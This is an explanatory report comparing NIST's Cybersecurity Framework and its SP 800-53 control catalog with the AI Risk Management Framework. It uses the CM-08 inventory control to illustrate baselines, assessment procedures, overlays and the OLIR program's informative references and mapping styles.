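# Control catalogs beneath outcome-based frameworks: SP 800-53 in cybersecurity and the search for an AI equivalent

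## Outcomes, controls and the references that join them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a guide to managing risk in the security of computer systems, and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to managing risk in artificial intelligence. NIST released the current version of the CSF, 2.0, in February 2024. It released the AI RMF in January 2023 and is now revising it. Each guide is essentially an ordered list of results that an organization should reach, and NIST leaves the choice of method to the organization. For cybersecurity, NIST also maintains Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a large catalog of concrete measures, and publishes links from the CSF's results to the catalog. It has no comparable catalog for the AI RMF.

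Comparing one entry on inventories from each list is enough to show how the lists differ.

### Two inventories

Entry ID.AM-01 in CSF 2.0 (NIST, 2024) reads, "Inventories of hardware managed by the organization are maintained." It doesn't specify how complete the inventories should be or how often anyone should check them. According to myctrl.tools, a site that reproduces NIST's official references, ID.AM-01 is linked to two entries in SP 800-53: PM-05, an inventory of the organization's systems, and CM-08, an inventory of the components inside each system.

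FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services for government use, gives the text of CM-08 on its *Configuration Management* page. The control requires an organization to write an inventory that accurately reflects the system, includes every component, and counts nothing twice. The inventory must be detailed enough for tracking and reporting, and it must record the information needed to hold someone accountable for each component. The organization must also review and update it at a set frequency. NIST left blanks for the organization to specify the information and the frequency.

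An assessor can test CM-08 by picking ten machines in the server room and looking for them in the inventory, then picking ten inventory entries and looking for the machines. If the organization set the review frequency to "monthly", she can ask for the last three reviews. Any of these checks can fail. NIST lets the organization decide how much detail is necessary and how often to review the inventory. The control is still testable because the organization has to commit to a value that an assessor can hold it to.

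The AI counterpart is GOVERN 1.6 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023): "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", with resources to match the organization's risk priorities. The next level down is the AI RMF Playbook, NIST's online collection of advice. Its *Govern* page suggests four actions for GOVERN 1.6, all beginning with the words "Establish policies". The policies should cover how to create and maintain the inventory, who is responsible for it, which models or systems it includes, and which attributes to record. NIST prefers an inventory of everything but accepts one limited to high-risk systems or those in high-stakes settings.

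The Playbook's advice has no blank to fill in for the frequency of review, no accuracy requirement and no procedure for an assessor. An organization that had signed four policies but left its spreadsheet empty could fairly say it had followed all the advice. NIST also describes the Playbook as voluntary and invites users to borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like.

The suggestions are sensible and cover much of what CM-08 covers. A competent drafter could probably turn them into a control in an afternoon, but many other entries in the AI RMF would be much harder to convert.

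### The terms

An outcome, such as ID.AM-01 or GOVERN 1.6, states a result that an organization should reach but not how to reach it. A control, such as CM-08, is a specified technical or organizational measure that someone can check is in place and working. A control catalog is a maintained, numbered collection of controls from which organizations select. Suggested actions, such as those attached to GOVERN 1.6, are advice with no set parameters or assessment procedure.

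An informative reference is a recorded link from an element of a framework to an element of another document that gives more detail on the subject. One example is the link from ID.AM-01 to CM-08. The same outcome also has informative references to, for example, a control in the annex of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and requirements in PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard.

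NIST defines informative references somewhat inconsistently. The glossary of CSF 2.0 defines an informative reference as a mapping, while NIST (2026), in a draft quick-start guide to these references, equates it with a crosswalk. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two terms in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*. A crosswalk records only that two elements are related, while a mapping also specifies the relationship. They caution that using either kind of reference does not demonstrate that an organization complies with anything. A link between a control and an outcome also does not guarantee that the control alone will achieve the outcome. NIST notes that a given SP 800-53 control may be only one of many references needed for a single outcome.

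The AI RMF also uses the words "catalog" and "control", in ways that can mislead. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) aims, among other things, to provide "a catalog of outcomes and approaches", which is a catalog in the everyday sense and contains no controls. Four of its entries do mention controls. Under MEASURE 1.2, for instance, an organization regularly assesses the effectiveness of its existing controls, and under MANAGE 3.1 it applies risk controls to AI resources from third parties. In these entries, NIST assumed that the organization already had controls from another source.

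Since these documents came out, US agencies have begun to write "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term in December. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order did not change existing legal definitions. The AI RMF has kept its name on NIST's website. This report uses "AI" except in official names.

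### How NIST built the two frameworks

NIST arranged both lists in three levels. Functions are the broadest groups, categories divide the functions, and subcategories are the smallest numbered outcomes. For example, ID.AM-01 is the first subcategory in the Asset Management category of the Identify function. The numbers in CSF 2.0 have gaps (there is no ID.AM-06) because NIST moved some outcomes when it revised the previous version and did not renumber the rest.

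| Framework | Function | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | Govern | 6 | 31 |
| | Identify | 3 | 21 |
| | Protect | 5 | 22 |
| | Detect | 2 | 11 |
| | Respond | 4 | 13 |
| | Recover | 2 | 8 |
| | All six functions | 22 | 106 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | Govern | 6 | 19 |
| | Map | 5 | 18 |
| | Measure | 4 | 22 |
| | Manage | 4 | 13 |
| | All four functions | 19 | 72 |

The functions of the CSF roughly follow the life of an attack. An organization learns what it owns and what threatens it, protects it, notices intrusions, responds, and restores what the intruder damaged. The Govern function sets the strategy and assigns responsibility for the rest. In the AI RMF, by contrast, an organization works out what an AI system is for and whom it could affect (Map), tests and monitors the system (Measure), and decides what to do about the risks it has found, which can include not deploying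 the system (Manage). The AI RMF also has a Govern function, which applies to all three.

Measure is the largest of the four AI functions and the one NIST was least sure about. In the same document, NIST named the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" as an obstacle to measuring AI risk. In the Map function, 15 of the 18 subcategories call for the organization to document something. An assessor can easily confirm that a document exists, but MAP 1.5 calls only for the organization to determine and document its risk tolerance, so any tolerance would satisfy it.

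To use either framework, an organization draws up profiles. A Current Profile records which outcomes it reaches today, a Target Profile records which ones it wants to reach, and the difference between them becomes a plan of action. A control catalog helps the organization write that plan. For the CSF, NIST recommends starting from the subcategories in the Target Profile and following the references to the associated SP 800-53 controls. An organization can find its gaps just as well with the AI RMF's Current and Target Profiles, but NIST offers suggested actions rather than controls for writing the plan.

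### Why NIST left the methods open

The most obvious reason is that users vary. NIST wrote the CSF for organizations of every size and sector, in any country, and chose technology-neutral outcomes. A water utility and a two-person accounting firm both benefit from knowing what hardware they own, but a framework that prescribed an automated network scan would be wrong for both. The utility may need to take special care with old pump controllers that react badly to such a scan, and the accountants can list their hardware on a sheet of paper.

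Methods also go out of date faster than results. NIST updates the CSF itself infrequently to keep it stable, and keeps the references and examples online, where it can change them more often. Executives, managers and technical staff are all supposed to discuss risk in terms of the same outcomes, and a board member can understand ID.AM-01 more quickly than CM-08.

All of this applies to AI, arguably more strongly, because AI changes quickly and is used in hiring, medicine and policing as well as in IT. NIST wanted the AI RMF to fit any AI technology and to stay neutral between legal regimes. Another argument for holding back on controls has no close parallel in cybersecurity. NIST warned in 2023 that measurement approaches for AI can be oversimplified or gamed, and a control based on a poor measurement would give a bad method official standing.

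An outcome that leaves the method open cannot by itself distinguish a serious effort from a token one. The CSF's Current Profile sets a lenient standard, covering outcomes that an organization is achieving "or attempting to achieve". This leniency is workable in cybersecurity because a customer or regulator who wants more can ask about the underlying controls. There are good reasons to keep methods out of the framework, but they all depend on the methods being set out in another document.

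### Five things to look for

Having a catalog is only part of what makes the cybersecurity arrangement work. Five things have to be there, and any of them can be absent while the others are present:

1. Specified controls. The text must contain conditions that an organization can fail to meet, as CM-08 does on completeness and double counting. Blanks are acceptable if the organization has to fill them.
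2. A rule for selecting controls. Hardly anyone needs a whole catalog, and an organization with a free choice may pick the cheap entries. SP 800-53 has baselines, which are preset selections for systems of a given impact level, and NIST describes overlays as a way to adapt the controls to a particular technology or setting.
3. Assessment procedures. These are written steps by which an assessor decides whether a control is in place and working. Without them, two assessors can look at the same inventory and disagree for no better reason than temperament.
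4. Evidence that the controls work. A control can be in place, pass its assessment and still do nothing to prevent harm. Whether organizations with accurate inventories suffer fewer break-ins is a question about the world, and nobody can answer it by inspecting the inventory.
5. Maintained mappings. Both ends of a link move. NIST issued CSF 2.0 in February 2024 and by May was asking for comments on a new crosswalk to SP 800-53, as Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST asks for feedback on online mapping of CSF 2.0* (2024) reported. The catalog has since moved on to release 5.2.0.

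For AI, some of these items can exist without the others. Mappings already exist. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links entries of the AI RMF to controls in a private catalog and states the type of each relationship. A mapping is only as useful as the controls it points to, so the other four items still need to be checked.

The items are not equally hard to supply. The first three and the fifth mostly require drafting and upkeep, and an AI inventory could have all of them fairly soon. A control for MEASURE 2.6 is harder to write. Under MEASURE 2.6, an organization demonstrates that an AI system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. Whoever writes the control has to know which test would show this. NIST listed the difficulty of "determining what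 to test" among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. It also judged that, in all but the simplest cases, developers could not document their AI practices to the standard expected of traditional engineering.

The trouble is that there is no agreed way to measure residual risk, not that the organization sets its own risk tolerance. The organization also sets its own review frequency under CM-08, and that does little harm because anyone can count the days between two reviews.

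## SP 800-53: how a mature control catalog works

NIST published the first edition of SP 800-53 in 2005, nine years before the first Cybersecurity Framework, to carry out the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). Congress passed FISMA in 2002, requiring every federal agency to run an information security program and NIST to write the standards. NIST wrote two short binding standards alongside the long catalog. Agencies must rate each system by the harm a breach could do (FIPS 199, 2004) and meet a set of minimum requirements by selecting controls from SP 800-53 (FIPS 200, 2006).

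Agencies were already using the fourth revision of SP 800-53 when the first Cybersecurity Framework appeared in February 2014, so NIST could refer to an existing catalog from the start. NIST published the current edition, Revision 5 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, in 2020 and last updated it in August 2025 as Release 5.2.0. Ron Ross, who led the work on Revision 5, said in NIST's announcement that organizations can use the catalog "together with any approach to risk management", so it doesn't depend on the Cybersecurity Framework.

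### The 20 families

FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* counts 1,014 active entries in NIST's current data file. Each entry is either a control or a control enhancement, which strengthens one control and makes no sense without it. NIST sorts the entries into 20 families.

| Family | Active entries | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Access Control (AC) | 131 | Who may use what, and with which rights |
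| Awareness and Training (AT) | 15 | Security training for staff |
| Audit and Accountability (AU) | 56 | Logs of what users and programs did |
| Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA) | 25 | Checking controls and approving systems for use |
| Configuration Management (CM) | 56 | What a system contains and who may change it |
| Contingency Planning (CP) | 49 | Backups and recovery |
| Identification and Authentication (IA) | 59 | Passwords, tokens and proof of identity |
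| Incident Response (IR) | 40 | Handling and reporting breaches |
| Maintenance (MA) | 28 | Repairs, and who carries them out |
| Media Protection (MP) | 20 | Storing, moving and wiping disks and papers |
| Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) | 51 | Doors, visitors, power and fire |
| Planning (PL) | 11 | Security plans and rules of behavior |
| Program Management (PM) | 37 | Duties of the whole organization |
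| Personnel Security (PS) | 17 | Screening, transfers and departures |
| Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency (PT) | 21 | Consent, notices and limits on use |
| Risk Assessment (RA) | 22 | Rating systems and scanning for weaknesses |
| System and Services Acquisition (SA) | 108 | What buyers demand of developers |
| System and Communications Protection (SC) | 139 | Network boundaries and encryption |
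| System and Information Integrity (SI) | 102 | Patches, malware and signs of attack |
| Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) | 27 | Tampered or counterfeit parts |

### One control from top to bottom

The text of CM-08 (CM-8 in older documents) on FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* contains six conditions, five on the contents of the inventory and one on its regular review. NIST's accompanying discussion explains the control without adding requirements. It explains, for instance, that components include software and firmware as well as hardware, and that a network scan can count a machine twice if it has addresses under two versions of the internet protocol.

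Organizations fill in the blank for the review frequency very differently. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) requires a review at least quarterly, while Tarleton State University's *CM-8* requires one annually. Cloudaware's *CM-8 System Component Inventory (L)(M)(H)*, a vendor's copy of a FedRAMP baseline, gives "at least monthly", although FedRAMP's own page now gives no figure and refers cloud providers to its rules on continuous monitoring. A supplier who says "we have implemented CM-08" may therefore review the inventory twelve times a year or only once, and a customer who needs to know the frequency has to ask.

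CM-08 also has eight active enhancements. The table shows which of them NIST put into its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

| Entry | What it adds | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-08 | The inventory itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-08(01) | Updates at every installation, removal or system update | No | Yes | Yes |
| CM-08(02) | Automated upkeep | No | No | Yes |
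| CM-08(03) | Automated detection of unauthorized components | No | Yes | Yes |
| CM-08(04) | The name, position or role of whoever is responsible | No | No | Yes |
| CM-08(06) | Assessed configurations and approved deviations | No | No | No |
| CM-08(07) | A central repository | No | No | No |
| CM-08(08) | Automated tracking by geographic location | No | No | No |
| CM-08(09) | Assignment of each component to a system, with an acknowledgment | No | No | No |

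The last four are optional. A company that ships laptops around the world might well choose CM-08(08), but NIST didn't think even a high-impact system needed it by default.

*CM-8 System Component Inventory*, a web copy of the text of CM-08, reproduces NIST's list of 17 related controls from nine families. One is SI-02, on fixing flaws. When a vendor announces a security flaw in one version of a web server, the people responsible for SI-02 check the inventory for machines that run it. They will probably miss any machine that isn't listed. CP-09, on backups, depends on the inventory in much the same way.

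### How an assessor reaches a finding

The assessment procedures are in a companion volume, SP 800-53A, which NIST (2022) updated to match Revision 5. For CM-08, NIST wrote six determination statements, one for each condition, and an assessor decides each one separately. *CM*, a web page that reproduces NIST's data, also lists the sources of evidence she can use. She can examine documents such as the inventory, the system design and the records of past reviews. She can also interview network administrators and the people who keep the inventory, and test the processes and tools used to maintain the inventory.

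In an invented example, an agency has set a quarterly review frequency, and its inventory for a benefits system lists 200 components. The assessor examines the review records and finds all four for the past year. In an interview, an administrator mentions that the team sometimes starts up test servers for a few weeks. The assessor then scans the network and finds 206 components, including six unlisted test servers. She marks the statement on completeness "other than satisfied", NIST's term for anything short of a confirmed pass, and names the six servers. She marks the statements on double counting, detail, accountability information and review frequency "satisfied". She has to use her judgment on accuracy, because an inventory that omits six servers is arguably inaccurate as well as incomplete.

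The agency then records the weakness in its plan of action and milestones, a list of known deficiencies with dates for fixing them. Another control, CA-05, requires it to keep that list. Under CA-06, a senior official decides whether the system may keep running in the meantime.

Even a control this plain has some wording that leaves room for argument. In the discussion of CM-08(02), NIST concedes that virtual machines are hard to monitor because they are invisible to the network when not in use. It accepts an inventory that is as complete "as is deemed reasonable" but doesn't specify who decides. An agency could use that wording to defend an inventory that omitted its test servers, but it couldn't dispute that the servers had responded to the scan.

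The moderate and high baselines require independent assessors, CA-02(01), but the low baseline does not, so an agency can assess its own low-impact systems. Only the high baseline requires penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in.

### From 1,014 entries to a usable set

The baselines are in SP 800-53B, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*. An agency first rates how much harm would follow if outsiders read a system's information, if someone altered it, and if it became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest becomes the impact level of the whole system. NIST calls this the high water mark. NIST's reasoning is that a failure of one kind usually leads to the others.

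*NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022), a blog analysis, counts 149 entries in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* also counts 370 in the high baseline, and NIST did not change the baselines in the 2025 release. Nearly two-thirds of the catalog is therefore in no security baseline. Under the high water mark, one moderate rating out of three brings in the whole moderate baseline, which has 138 more entries than the low one.

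NIST designed the baselines around a fairly ordinary office network. It assumed that the systems are general purpose and connected, that several people use them, and that the organization has the staff and money to carry out the controls, though it notes that small businesses and municipalities may not. It did not assume that the organization faces malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats, the well-funded attackers who may stay inside a network for months. An organization that faces either will likely need more controls than its baseline contains. I expect this to matter most for high-impact systems, since those are the systems such attackers want.

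Agencies tailor a baseline to their own circumstances. They can drop a control for wireless networks if they have no such networks, or rely on a control that another office already provides. If they can't carry out a control, they can use a compensating control instead. For example, a small office with too few people to separate duties might audit more often. An agency can also undo some of the effect of the high water mark. If a system is rated moderate only because of confidentiality, the agency may be able to leave out controls that serve availability alone.

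An agency that tailors a baseline must account for every control in it, so it can't simply pick the cheapest ones. It records its reason for each omission, and a responsible official approves the omission. The agency may consider cost, but NIST expects a defensible decision based on risk, and agencies may not drop controls that the law requires.

An overlay does the same job for a whole class of systems, so that each owner doesn't have to start again. NIST suggests overlays for health care, cloud services, weapons systems and space, among others, and warns that widely different overlays on one topic may be counterproductive. The U.S. Department of Education uses the word for requirements it adds across its own systems, including four for CM-08. One of these has staff use monitoring tools from a federal program to confirm that listed assets are on the network. The department also extended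 CM-08(01) to its low-impact systems, which NIST had not done. NIST has chosen overlays to adapt the catalog to the security of AI systems.

### The catalog as data

NIST also publishes the controls and their assessment procedures in a machine-readable format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). Every control and every blank has an identifier. FedRAMP's configuration management page, for example, lists a blank in CM-11 as "cm-11_odp.03", next to NIST's label ("frequency") and FedRAMP's own value. Software can read all of this without anyone retyping it, and when NIST changes a control, a program can compare the old and new files and list the differences.

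This makes some assessment work easier to automate, which NIST covers in a separate series, IR 8011. Checking an inventory is a good candidate because a script can compare a scan with a list every night. It would be harder for a script to detect that the team starts up test servers for a few weeks.

### Two other ways to select controls

ISO/IEC 27001 has no baselines. An organization assesses its own risks and decides which controls it needs, from any source. It then compares its choices with Annex A, a list of 93 controls in the 2022 edition, to make sure it has overlooked nothing. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls, the reasons for them, whether they are in place, and why it left out any Annex A controls. Two certified companies can have quite different controls, so a customer should ask for the statement as well as the certificate. OSA's *CM-08 Information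 System Component Inventory* links CM-08 to control 5.9 in the companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002. Annex A's version of 5.9 is one sentence long and has no review frequency.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, makes more of the decisions for its users. Version 8.1 of its CIS Controls, from 2024, has 18 controls divided into 153 specific measures called safeguards. CIS sorts the safeguards into three implementation groups, each including the one before. The smallest, IG1, has 56 safeguards and is meant for everyone, including small firms with little expertise. An organization chooses its group based on its resources and how sensitive its data and services are. The hardware inventory is safeguard 1.1, in IG1, and CIS itself sets the minimum review frequency at twice a year.

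| | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | CIS Controls 8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,014 entries in 20 families | 93 controls in 4 themes | 153 safeguards in 18 controls |
| Starting set | 149, 287 or 370 entries | Whatever the organization's risk assessment calls for | 56, 130 or 153 safeguards |
| Basis for choosing | Harm a breach could do | The organization's own risks | Resources and sensitivity |
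| Reasons for omissions | In the security plan | In the statement of applicability | No set document |
| Review of the inventory | Organization fills in the frequency | No frequency given | At least twice a year |

CIS is probably easiest for a two-person accounting firm, which could start on IG1 without a formal risk assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 suits a company that knows its risks and wants a certificate that customers abroad will recognize. An organization using SP 800-53 has a fixed starting point but can depart from it if it explains why.

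### What maturity consists of

Other organizations cite CM-08 by number in their policies, so NIST has to be careful when it changes the numbering. In Revision 5, it moved the rule against double counting from an enhancement, CM-08(05), into the control itself. It marked the enhancement as withdrawn, recorded where the text had gone and left the number unused. Even a cosmetic change makes work for them. When NIST added leading zeros in 2023, turning CM-8 into CM-08, the Department of Education edited the identifiers in its own standard to match.

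The public can follow and contribute to changes in the catalog. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page that NIST still updates, gives the dates for the latest revision, which followed an executive order calling for more guidance on software patches. NIST issued draft changes on 22 July 2025, took comments for two weeks, showed a preview on 22 August and released the final text on 27 August. It added one control and two enhancements and revised one existing enhancement. Two weeks is not long for a busy security team to comment, but NIST (2025) also accepts suggestions for new controls at any time, and anyone can read the comments on a draft. Users also get time to adapt. After the first of these smaller releases, NIST (2023) let organizations already on Revision 5 put off the changes until Release 6.0.0.

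The assessment procedures have sometimes lagged behind the controls. NIST issued the Revision 5 controls in September 2020 but didn't issue the matching procedures until January 2022, so for sixteen months assessors had only the old procedures for the new controls. In 2025, NIST released updates to both together (NIST, 2025).

A catalog also needs people who can assess whether its controls are in place. Inspectors general evaluate agencies' security programs every year under FISMA, and FedRAMP has long relied on accredited outside assessors for cloud services. Their skills carry over to other work, such as assessing contractors that hold sensitive government information, for which NIST has a related assessment guide. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* adopts that guide with no substantial technical changes.

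Much of the demand for those assessors comes from the law. Federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them must implement a minimum set of controls from SP 800-53. Texas requires Tarleton State to implement CM-08. National security systems are outside those FISMA requirements, but CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), the instruction for those systems, builds on the same catalog. Because these users can't abandon the catalog when a control is badly worded, they have good reason to ask NIST to fix it. They also have to use the catalog whether or not anyone has shown that a given control prevents break-ins.

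## Informative references and the OLIR program: linking outcomes to controls

An organization that chooses an outcome from the Cybersecurity Framework still has to find the relevant entries among the 1,014 in SP 800-53. In the 2014 edition of the framework, NIST listed them beside each subcategory in a column called "Informative References". For the subcategory on hardware inventory, NIST listed CM-8 and passages from several other documents, including ISO/IEC 27001 and COBIT, a framework for managing corporate IT.

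Barrett, Keller and colleagues (2024), in NIST's guidance for people who submit references, explain that NIST printed only a small subset of them to keep its frameworks readable. The printed column of references also went out of date, because each document in it was revised on its own schedule. ISO renumbered the controls in Annex A in 2022, but the 2018 edition of the CSF gave the old numbers, and NIST didn't replace it until 2024.

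NIST therefore began moving the references to an online catalog, now run by its National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program. *Cybersecurity Framework Online Informative References (OLIR) Submissions* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2019) set out the first specification. An archived copy of NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog* from December 2020 has 15 entries, 12 of which link a document to version 1.1 of the CSF. NIST submitted six of the entries, and private organizations, including CIS for its Controls and ISACA for COBIT, submitted the other nine.

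When NIST released CSF 2.0 in February 2024, it left the informative references column out of the printed framework. That month it also revised the OLIR program's two manuals, IR 8278 and IR 8278A, and published IR 8477, a report on how to describe the relationship between two documents.

### How a reference gets into the catalog

Each reference links a focal document, which is always one of NIST's, to a reference document, which can be a standard, a product or a training course. SP 800-53 can be either. NIST has published a crosswalk with the CSF as the focal document and SP 800-53 as the reference document, and has drafted an entry with the roles reversed.

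Outside experts can submit references too. P-SSCRM (2026) reports that by February 2026 NIST had accepted a crosswalk between P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risk, and NIST's framework for secure software development.

A submitter first signs a participation agreement and downloads a spreadsheet in which NIST has listed every element of the focal document. The submitter fills in the related elements of the other document, runs the result through NIST's submission tool and posts it on a public website. NIST screens the submission, lists it as a draft and takes public comments for 30 days. The submitter then has 30 days to respond, after which NIST either marks the reference final or works with the submitter on a new draft.

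Later changes go through a similar process. If a change might force users to redo work based on the old version, the submitter starts the process again. Adding new relationships requires another 30-day comment period, but correcting typos does not. Submitters agree to maintain their references and to answer NIST's questions within ten business days, but they can leave the program with ten business days' notice. A link that an organization relies on may therefore be unmaintained a month later.

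Keller and colleagues classify references in two ways. An owner reference comes from the organization that owns the reference document, and a non-owner reference comes from anyone else. A reference is unilateral if NIST doesn't own the reference document and hasn't validated the reference's assertions. It is bilateral if NIST owns the document and has either written the reference or agreed to it. The examples below are from the 2020 catalog, sorted by the 2024 definitions.

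| Owner of the reference document | Who made the reference | Classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST | Owner, bilateral | SP 800-171 to CSF 1.1 |
| NIST | An outside expert, with NIST's agreement | Non-owner, bilateral | None in the 2020 catalog |
| Another organization | The same organization | Owner, unilateral | CIS Controls 7.1 to CSF 1.1 |
| Another organization | Someone else | Non-owner, unilateral | OpenFAIR, a method of risk analysis, to CSF 1.1 |

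The distinction between bilateral and unilateral references is useful because some pairs of documents have several references, though "bilateral" is an odd name for a link that NIST made by itself between two of its own documents. Keller and colleagues generally prefer bilateral references to unilateral ones, owner references to non-owner ones, and mappings to crosswalks. On the current web page of its *Informative Reference Catalog*, NIST directs federal civilian agencies to use NIST's references first, then those of other agencies, and third parties' references only if the government has produced none.

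A third party's reference can reach "final" status without NIST testing whether its mappings are correct. According to the submission guidance, NIST screens submissions for "completeness and accuracy", but in the March 2026 draft of a quick-start guide to references, it describes its checks as limited tests of whether a submission follows the specification. In the program's FAQ, NIST gives no guarantees and leaves users to do their own due diligence. A final reference from a third party has the right format and has been open to comment, but there may be no expert outside the submitting organization who has checked every row.

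### Three ways to describe a link

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, define the three styles of reference that NIST accepts.

The simplest kind of mapping is the concept crosswalk. For example, one links ID.RA-01, an outcome on identifying and recording weaknesses in an organization's assets, to CA-2, the control on assessing other controls. An assessment may well uncover weaknesses, but the crosswalk doesn't show whether CA-2 is sufficient for the outcome, necessary for it, or merely helpful. NIST's own references from the CSF to SP 800-53, the best-known link between outcomes and controls, are crosswalks, the least informative kind of mapping.

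A supportive relationship mapping specifies how one element helps to achieve another. The mapper chooses "supports", "is supported by", "identical" (the same words), "equivalent" (the same meaning in different words) or "contrary". For the first two, the mapper can also add one of three properties:

- "Example of" means that the supporting element is one way to achieve the other, which an organization could also achieve without it.
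- "Integral to" means that the supporting element is a necessary part of the other.
- "Precedes" means that an organization must have the supporting element in place first.

In NIST's example, a certificate authority (a service that issues and signs digital certificates) supports PR.AA-01, the CSF outcome on managing identities and credentials. The relationship has the property "example of" because a company can manage passwords without running a certificate authority. The same property would probably suit the relationship between CM-08 and ID.AM-01, the hardware inventory outcome. The two-person accounting firm that lists its hardware on a sheet of paper achieves ID.AM-01, even if it has never set a review frequency and so doesn't meet CM-08.

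In a set theory relationship mapping, the mapper treats each element as a set of ideas and compares the two sets.

| Relationship | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | The second element has everything in the first, and more | Physical access to data and devices (Privacy Framework PR.AC-P2), compared with physical access to assets (CSF 1.1 PR.AC-2) |
| Superset of | The first element has everything in the second, and more | The same pair in the opposite order |
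| Intersects with | The elements overlap, but each has something extra | Safeguards for critical services (CSF 1.1 PR), compared with safeguards for data processing (Privacy Framework PR-P) |
| Equal | The elements are the same, though perhaps in different words | The outcomes on resilience in CSF 2.0 (PR.IR-03) and the Privacy Framework (PR.PT-P4) |
| Not related to | The elements have nothing in common | A hardware inventory, compared with the screening of job applicants (an invented example) |

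The mapper must also give a rationale for the comparison. A syntactic rationale compares the words, a semantic one compares their meanings, and a functional one compares what happens when an organization carries them out. The choice of rationale can change which relationship the mapper reports. For example, PR.AC-1 in CSF 1.1 covers credentials for authorized "devices, users and processes", and an almost identical outcome in the Privacy Framework covers "individuals, processes, and devices". The two only intersect when compared syntactically, but they are semantically equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing. NIST treats them as equal in its published mapping.

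A mapper can turn either kind of mapping into a crosswalk by deleting the relationship types. Some set theory relationships also convert automatically into supportive ones. For instance, "equal" becomes "equivalent", and "subset of" becomes "supports" with the property "integral to". Mappers can't convert "intersects with" automatically because it doesn't specify what the two elements share, so an expert has to reread both texts.

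### From requirement 3.4.1 to four outcomes

Many pairs of documents have no reference linking them directly. If both have references to the same focal document, a user can pair their elements through it. NIST calls the result a derived relationship mapping, and its comparison tool generates these mappings on request.

Keller and colleagues give an example that starts from SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. A contractor who already follows SP 800-171 and wants to know what it contributes to the CSF would proceed as follows:

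1. She begins with requirement 3.4.1, which in Revision 2 covers baseline configurations (agreed settings for each system) and inventories.
2. The reference from SP 800-171 to SP 800-53 links 3.4.1 to CM-8.
3. The reference from the CSF to SP 800-53 links four subcategories to CM-8: ID.AM-01, ID.AM-02, PR.PS-03 and DE.CM-09.
4. She reads the four subcategories against 3.4.1 and decides for herself how much they have in common.

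Only the last step can tell her whether the work she has done for 3.4.1 achieves anything in the CSF.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What meeting 3.4.1 contributes |
|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-01 | Inventories of hardware | Most of it, for the systems that SP 800-171 covers |
| ID.AM-02 | Inventories of software, services and systems | Part of it, since her inventory may omit services from outside suppliers |
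| PR.PS-03 | Maintaining, replacing and removing hardware according to risk | Little, since a complete inventory can include a server that should have gone years ago |
| DE.CM-09 | Monitoring hardware and software for signs of trouble | A list of what to monitor, but no monitoring |

A contractor that meets SP 800-171 may fall short even on ID.AM-01. SP 800-171 applies to the systems that handle or protect the government's information, so the contractor could have a complete inventory of those systems but no record of the laptops in its sales department.

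The example is also out of date. In May 2024, three months after Keller and colleagues published it, NIST issued Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which moved the inventory to its own requirement, 03.04.10. Requirement 03.04.01 now covers only baseline configurations, so a contractor who applied the old reference to the new numbering would arrive at the wrong control.

Some chains of this kind would be valid if the elements were mathematical sets. Here, A and B are the two elements, and E is the focal element they share.

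| What the references establish | What follows for A and B in strict set theory |
|---|---|
| A equals E, and B equals E | A equals B |
| A is a subset of E, and E is a subset of B | A is a subset of B |
| A and B are both supersets of E | They share at least E |
| A and B are both subsets of E | Nothing |
| A and B both intersect with E | Nothing |
| Both references are crosswalks | Nothing |

For instance, a rule against double counting and a rule on review frequency are both subsets of CM-08, but an organization can follow one and ignore the other.

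Even for the "equal" relationship in the first row, Keller and colleagues warn that the two elements needn't be identical and that carrying out one does not imply compliance with the other. One reason is that "equal" is always relative to a rationale. If one mapper judged A equal to E in meaning and another judged B equal to E in results, it doesn't follow that A equals B.

Another reason is that compliance depends on what an organization has actually done and on details outside the text that the mappers compared. The U.S. Department of Education and Tarleton State University both require the same control, CM-08, but an inventory that Tarleton State reviews once a year would fail the department's requirement for quarterly review.

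Derived mappings can still save a lot of reading. The contractor had to compare 3.4.1 with four subcategories instead of all 106. NIST treats derived mappings as a starting point for analysis and does not consider them verified or authoritative.

### What NIST leaves to the mapper

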